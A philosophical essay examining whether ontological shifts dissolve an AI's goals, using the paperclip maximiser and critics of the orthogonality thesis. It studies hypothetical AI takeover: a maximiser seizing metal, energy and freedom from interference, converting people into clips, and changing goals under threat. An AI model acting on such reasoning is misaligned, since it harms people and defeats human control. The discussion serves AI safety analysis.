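If the AI's final goal is to do what its designers want, it can ask them whether they would like small clips. If they want something to hold their papers together, they will probably say no. The AI now makes paperclips only because the designers want them, so paperclips are a subgoal. Fuller's method works here because subgoals have purposes. This doesn't contradict the argument, but it shows that the problem depends on how designers set up the goal. If the designers had an answer in mind, the AI's doubt is also ordinary uncertainty. It can assign probabilities to the two readings, and asking may be worth as much as half a million paperclips.

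Suppose the AI's final goal is still paperclips, but "paperclip" means whatever the designers meant by it. Their purpose could then help fix the meaning. If they would all have said that a thing too small to hold paper isn't a paperclip, the AI's goal excludes such things, whatever the AI itself cares about. The missing-purpose argument fails in this case, because someone else's purpose can settle what the agent's goal is about. But this is true only if the AI's goal depends on what the designers meant. A maximiser that has learned to value objects of a certain kind might understand the designers' purpose perfectly and have no reason to follow it.

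The designers' intentions also leave some cases undecided. The designers may never have thought about 0.1-gram paperclips, or one of them may have wanted office supplies and another an impressive production figure. If the AI's final goal is to defer to them, it has no further purpose it could use to choose which designer to follow, or whether to go by what they want now or what they would want after a week's thought.

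Deference has one advantage in that the designers are still available to decide. They can rule on small clips when the question comes up, much as speakers of a language can agree on what to call a surrogate mother. But if they had no view beforehand, their answer may depend on how the AI phrases the question. They could say yes to "Would you like ten times as many paperclips?" but no to "May I make clips too small to be useful?" Neither answer would misreport what the designers had wanted, because they had no preference before the AI asked.

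## What follows for the claim that goals dissolve?

An AI that has decided whether small clips count, or has let its designers decide, still has a goal to pursue. So the mere existence of undecided cases doesn't stop an agent from acting. The dissolution thesis requires the stronger claim that an ontological shift leaves so much undecided that the agent has nothing left to aim at. Some of the conclusions that critics of orthogonality have drawn from ontological shifts don't depend on that claim.

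### What the critics conclude

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, comes closest to the dissolution thesis. When their picture of the world collapses, a few people despair or join a cult, but most carry on. Gillis thinks they can do so because they have no single, fixed utility function. People weigh things differently in the morning than in the evening. They also roughly simulate other people's points of view and keep parts of them. On this account, all these versions of a person respond separately to a disturbing discovery. Some get nowhere, others find something they can still care about, and the results merge, which shifts the person's values a little.

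Gillis argues that if this is the only way to get through an ontological shift, any mind that can do science must be open to value drift. An AI would have to do pioneering science to improve itself fast enough to take over the world, so its goal would drift away from paperclips before it could take over. An AI that kept its paperclip goal would stay limited enough for people to notice and destroy it.

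The argument's "if" is its weak point, because Gillis describes how humans cope but doesn't show that nothing else would work. De Blanc's toy agent moved from a four-square model to a five-square one using a translation and a single utility function. An agent can also make predictions with a new theory while still scoring the results with an old concept, much as a chemist who has given up phlogiston can still say what would have counted as phlogiston.

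Jessica Taylor's more moderate obliqueness thesis is that growing intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones. One of Taylor's arguments is that more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies. Since a utility function is most naturally written in terms of some ontology, an agent's utility function will tend to vary with its intelligence.

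Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to carry an old utility function into a new ontology. If the new picture only added detail to the old one, the translation would be easy. But suppose you have the layout of a house wrong, and it has more rooms than you thought, with doors in different places. To line up your plan with the real house, you have to stretch some parts and squash others. You could look for the translation that distorts least, as de Blanc did, but then somebody has to choose a measure of distortion, and Taylor thinks this choice is more a preference than something rationality can settle. (A commenter replied that a few unsatisfying attempts are weak evidence that the problem has no solution. Taylor has promised to drop the argument if somebody finds one.)

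If the old goal already had gaps, though, some of this stretching doesn't distort it. An agent that starts counting welded clips after a shift isn't departing from its old goal, because that goal didn't specify whether welded clips count.

Taylor adds that paperclips seem most relevant to minds of roughly human intelligence and become a less natural category for more intelligent ones. This is probably true, but an unnatural category can still have sharp boundaries. "Gold examined before the year 3000 or silver not examined before then" is a very unnatural category, yet it has hardly any more undecided cases than "gold" and "silver" do. So paperclips could become a strange thing for an agent to want without the concept becoming less definite.

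*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from 2026, treats the strangeness as a disadvantage. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that we shouldn't expect real training and competition to produce one. To go on wanting paperclips, a very capable agent has to keep translating between fundamental physics and a "leaky, macro-scale monkey-abstraction of bent wire". It also has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that aim directly at intelligence and power. The essay argues that these rivals may well win if the competition is ruthless enough.

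How much this matters depends on how much translation slows the maximiser's growth, which the essay doesn't estimate. If a rival's resources double every year and translation slows the maximiser's growth by 1%, then after 100 years the rival has doubled 100 times and the maximiser 99 times, so the rival has only twice the resources. The maximiser may also be able to put off translation, since it doesn't need to know what counts as a paperclip while it is just gathering metal and energy. According to the essay, an agent could do this, but its motives probably wouldn't stay intact through long reflection and competition. The essay also includes the possibility that a maximiser wins early and then locks in its victory.

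One commenter objected that physics students rarely change their tastes in art when they learn quantum mechanics. The reply was that a college course doesn't make anyone orders of magnitude more intelligent. That's true, but if a new ontology changes people's values only when it comes with a huge rise in intelligence, the ontology may not be the cause.

### Goals with gaps from the start

A defender of orthogonality can use latent indeterminacy to give a quick answer to the dissolution thesis. "Paperclip" had undecided cases before anyone revised their physics, and people made paperclips anyway. Doctors kept treating patients after ventilators had made it unclear who was dead. Even an agent with no further purpose can pursue an indeterminate goal, as long as some of its plans are better than others on every sharpening. So if an agent could pursue its goal before the shift despite the gaps,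 gaps alone can't end the pursuit afterwards. The dissolution thesis depends on the assumption that an agent can't pursue a goal that fails to rank the states it believes possible. That is plausible if the goal ranks hardly any of those states, but not if it leaves out only a few.

A defender of the dissolution thesis can answer that the number of undecided cases matters. A welded clip is a rare fault, but the maximiser would be in a very different position if a shift in its world model made the steel clips in every shop undecided cases.

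Whether this answer works can depend on how much the shift leaves undecided. Suppose an AI can run either a north factory that would make 1,000,000 clips or a south factory that would make 900,000. Then a shift leaves it undecided whether a share q of each factory's output counts as clips. If the undecided output differs in kind between the factories, one sharpening could exclude all of the north's and include all of the south's. On that sharpening the north makes 1,000,000 × (1 − q) clips and the south makes 900,000, so the north is better on every sharpening only if q is below 10%. If 1% is undecided, the AI still ranks the north first, but if 20% is undecided, it has no ranking of the two.

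If the undecided clips at both factories are of the same kind, every sharpening either includes them all or excludes them all. The north factory then comes out ahead for any q below 100%. At 100%, the factories tie if the sharpening excludes the clips, and the north factory still comes out ahead if it includes them. So we can't tell from the number of undecided cases alone whether a goal still guides action. The damage is worst when the agent has to compare undecided things of different kinds.

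Undecided cases that are now rare can also become common without any ontological shift. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) asks whether clips still count as paperclips if nobody could ever use them, because the AI has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. Such a clip would be rare today, but once a maximiser has converted the whole planet, every clip is like that, even if the AI still has the physics it started with.

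It's harder to find a change of ontology that does this. Petersen also asks about paperclips in computer-simulated worlds. Suppose nothing settles whether those count, and the AI then discovers that its own world is a simulation, so every clip it has ever seen is a simulated one. The steel clips in shops were the clearest cases we had, so it seems better to say that simulated clips of that sort were paperclips all along than to say that the steel clips have become doubtful. The doubt is limited to unusual cases, such as clips in a simulation that the AI runs itself, just as the doubt about "bonded" is limited to the few carbon atoms breaking free of a diamond.

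This doesn't prove that no shift could make the central cases indeterminate. But someone who thinks the goal dissolves ought to name a shift and explain how it makes it unclear whether ordinary paperclips count as paperclips. None of Gillis, Taylor, or the 2026 essay does that.

### Was there ever a goal?

When Tegmark posted Yudkowsky's email about the souls example, a commenter replied that a goal can be reinterpreted in several ways after a shift and that nothing forces any one of them. So the original "utility function" wasn't really one, because it ranked actions only relative to a choice of interpretation. If goals are just as indeterminate before any shift, then perhaps no agent with a goal about the outside world has ever had a fixed goal.

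Tegmark encourages this conclusion by setting a very high standard. Leaving quantum effects aside, he writes, a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in our universe should be arranged at the end of time, and it isn't clear that time has an end. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) thinks that nobody could meet this standard even in principle, because there is no unambiguous way to pick out particles, positions and times. The definition of the metre, for instance, relies on the terms "light", "vacuum" and "second", which rely on other terms, and the whole network rests on physical theories that could turn out to be wrong. Totschnig concludes that a goal is "never completely well-defined".

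But a goal doesn't have to meet Tegmark's standard. He gives winning a game of chess as an example of a clear-cut goal, yet it doesn't specify where most of the pieces end up. A goal can rank some outcomes without ranking them all or specifying a single best one. If the goal is to make paperclips, a tonne of 1-gram clips ranks above a tonne of unused steel whether the minimum weight for a paperclip is 1 gram or 0.1 grams. Almost every possible arrangement of the solar system's atoms contains no paperclips by any definition, so even a goal with many gaps excludes most possible outcomes.

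How much a goal excludes depends on how similar its interpretations are. Two unrelated rankings would put only half of all pairs of outcomes in the same order, and five would all match on only one pair in sixteen. A goal with interpretations that different would hardly guide anyone. The sharpenings of "paperclip" share their clear cases, so they produce closely related rankings. The sharpenings of "the meaningfulness of human life" may not.

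The commenter is right that few goals about the world determine a utility function in the strict sense, which gives a number to every possible state. But this doesn't support the dissolution thesis, since growing intelligence can't remove content from a goal that never had it. The goals that critics expect to replace paperclips would also be indeterminate. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that if agents converge on anything, it will be intelligence itself, but "intelligence" surely has more undecided cases than "paperclip". For example, it is unclear whether an agent has become more intelligent if it plans better than before but learns more slowly.

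### Who chooses the sharpening?

Suppose the AI has to choose among several open sharpenings of its goal concept. Petersen and Totschnig both think a highly intelligent agent could make this choice for reasons, and that its goal might change a great deal as a result.

Petersen begins by noting that the goal "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or C-clamps, or clips so flimsy that they would snap in use. Showing the AI a sample and asking for more things like it only helps if somebody specifies what counts as "like" the sample. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn its final goal.

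It looks impossible for an AI to revise its final goal by reasoning. If it revises the goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He answers it with specificationism, the view that some reasoning about what to do consists of making vague ends more specific. The AI judges each attempt to specify its goal by coherence, meaning how well its beliefs, goals and plans fit together. For example, coherence excludes a goal that both demands and prohibits clips under 20 nanometres long, but Petersen thinks coherence is too formal to be a goal itself. An AI that has to work out what its goal is would therefore already be reasoning about ends as well as means.

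Petersen then tries to argue from there to ethics. An AI that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp boundary between its future self and its descendants, and it tries to pass its goal on to all of them. Petersen thinks it will see that its designers stood in the same relation to it as it does to its descendants, and so will try to make its goal cohere with theirs. They wanted paperclips for a purpose, so it will make useful ones. Other people shaped the designers' goals in turn, so the AI ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

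The step from descendants to designers is doubtful. A maximiser has a reason to give its descendants its own goal, because they will then make more paperclips, but adopting its designers' goal would usually lead it to make fewer. Yudkowsky similarly says in an email to Tegmark that the argument for stable goals concerns the utility function an AI has, not respect for its makers' intentions. Coherence also doesn't determine whether the minimum weight should be 1 gram or 0.1 grams, since an AI could follow either rule with perfect consistency. And coherence doesn't guarantee decency, as Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering.

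Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent AIs would automatically be ethical. He also allows that his argument may not cover simple goals. If designers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and range of sizes, the AI might have nothing left to learn, and we would "still be in serious trouble".

Totschnig thinks Petersen doesn't need this exception, because technical terms depend on theories too. He imagines people today receiving instructions that mention the aether or vital force. They would have to decide whether to follow what the writers meant at the time or what the writers would have meant if they had known what we know. Lawyers have long argued about a similar question when they interpret constitutions. An AI would have to take a side after every scientific revolution, and we can't predict which. Totschnig argues that the AI is in effect deciding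 for itself what its goal is, even if the words of the goal stay the same.

He also rejects Bostrom's argument that a rational agent has a reason to protect its final goals. He thinks a general AI would understand that a goal has force only if some value or principle supports it. It would adopt goals that seemed valid given the values it recognised, and it could rationally abandon the goal of making paperclips if it found nothing to support it.

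An AI could understand all this without changing its goal. A final goal never has further support, so it isn't clear why a maximiser would treat the lack of it as a defect. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) recalls a biologist asking him why a superintelligent AI couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips. He replied that if the AI switched, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips, but to do so until it found something worthier. He admits that this is a bit circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. His reply therefore doesn't rule out a maximiser changing its goal, though Totschnig hasn't shown that one would.

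When no reason supports one sharpening over another, the AI has to pick arbitrarily, however long it thinks first. The result needn't favour humans. An AI that accepts 0.1-gram clips and an AI that requires 1-gram clips would both melt down your car to make them. Petersen suggests that a maximiser would be much less threatening under a sharpening that requires paperclips to have a reasonable chance of being useful, since the maximiser would then have to leave some paper and some people. But it might not need many people, and it could confine them to an office for life.

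### What is left of orthogonality

The weak form of Yudkowsky's orthogonality thesis requires only that each goal have at least one possible agent that pursues it. Such an agent could fill every gap in its goal by picking a sharpening, even arbitrarily, and keep pursuing the goal. The 2026 essay concedes this form of the thesis, and Taylor's argument is mainly against the strong form. Gillis's argument would threaten the weak form only if no possible mind could keep its goal through an ontological shift.

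Defenders of weak orthogonality have to give up the idea that the agent's goal is fully determinate throughout, but this is a small concession. *General purpose intelligence*, which defends a slightly narrower thesis than Bostrom's, argues that superintelligent agents with "essentially arbitrary goals" can exist. Those goals have to include partly indeterminate ones, since hardly any goals about the world are fully determinate.

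According to the strong form, the only difficulty in pursuing a goal comes from the goal itself. Taylor reads this as implying something about the length of computer programs:

length of the agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

An agent with an old goal and a new ontology also needs the translation φ. The length of φ depends on the goal and on how much the agent's ontology has changed. If φ is long for some goals and short for others, the sum is no longer correct. A defender can reply that a superintelligence needs most of φ anyway, because to predict what people in an office will do, it must be able to identify the paperclips in terms of its own physics.

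This reply works for clear cases but not for undecided ones. In Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay for paperclips, humans who weren't sure about a 0.1-gram clip could find out whether the aliens would pay for it. A maximiser that wants paperclips for their own sake has no customer to ask. This extra difficulty is small, since the maximiser can just pick, but the strong form implies that there is none. Yudkowsky could blame the goal, as he does when someone asks for a number of apples that is both even and odd. But if a few undecided cases are enough to excuse a failure, the strong form implies little about most goals.

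*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* also challenges strong orthogonality, but without relying on undecided cases. It argues that an AGI might rewrite its own utility function to bargain better or to resist blackmail. In an example from Häggström, a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it obeys. It abandons its goal because the goal is clear enough to rank the two outcomes, which is nearly the opposite of what the dissolution thesis describes.

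Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, also assesses Tegmark's challenge, alongside challenges from self-reference, moral realism and the messiness of human motives. The framework combines orthogonality with the claim that agents with very different final goals will share many subgoals, such as acquiring resources. Judging the four challenges together, Häggström finds that they raise questions about the framework's validity and scope but are "far from conclusive", and he calls for caution about its predictions and for more rigorous foundations. This seems right, at least for Tegmark's challenge. The discovery that there are no souls would empty an AI's goal if that goal were about souls, but Tegmark describes no discovery that would do the same to a goal about paperclips.

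In the 2021 paper, Häggström pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals, and asks where such paths can end. They can end almost anywhere if orthogonality holds, but they all end at the same point if every sufficiently intelligent agent discovers one true morality and obeys it. We could picture a goal with gaps as a region in this space instead of a point, which shrinks each time the agent sharpens the goal. An agent that only sharpens its goal never leaves the region where it started, and for "paperclip", nearly all of that region is far from human welfare.

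### What follows for safety

Most of these critics don't expect the failure of strong orthogonality to make AI safe. Gillis writes that the argument leaves "huge classes of dangerous AI", and expects a dangerous maximiser to drift towards another, possibly very alien, goal before it takes over. The 2026 essay does not guarantee that the winning agents will be compatible with humans. Häggström (2020), in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, quotes a similar conclusion from the work on strategic changes of goal, that nothing in the analysis weakens the arguments about the risks of AGI.

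Totschnig thinks the fear of a paperclip AI is unfounded, and so is the hope of keeping a human-level or superhuman AI under our control. But his argument about meaning relies on the premise that we can't predict how an AI will come to understand its goal. If we can't predict that, we can't rule out that it will understand the goal in a way that leads it to cover the planet with paperclips.

Indeterminacy may not even delay the danger. A paperclip maximiser needs metal, energy and freedom from interference before it makes any clips. Two tonnes of steel are better than one whether a clip must weigh at least 1 gram or at least 0.1 grams, so the AI has a reason to take the second tonne before it has settled which clips count. It has to choose a minimum weight only when it uses the steel, and by then it has already taken the steel from its previous owner.

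Gillis takes some comfort in the idea that a maximiser too rigid to survive an ontological shift would also be too poor at science to get far. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives a reason to doubt this. An AI that never reflects on its goal could still cause enormous damage with access to automated laboratories, hacking tools and money.

If ontological shifts dissolved the goal of making paperclips, they would presumably also dissolve the goal of protecting humans, since "human" has undecided cases of both kinds. If both goals survive with gaps, the AI that protects humans has more serious choices to make. It has to decide whether "human" covers a frozen embryo or a patient with no brain function, and therefore whether to protect them, whereas a maximiser's choice of 1 gram over 0.1 grams affects only the size of its clips.
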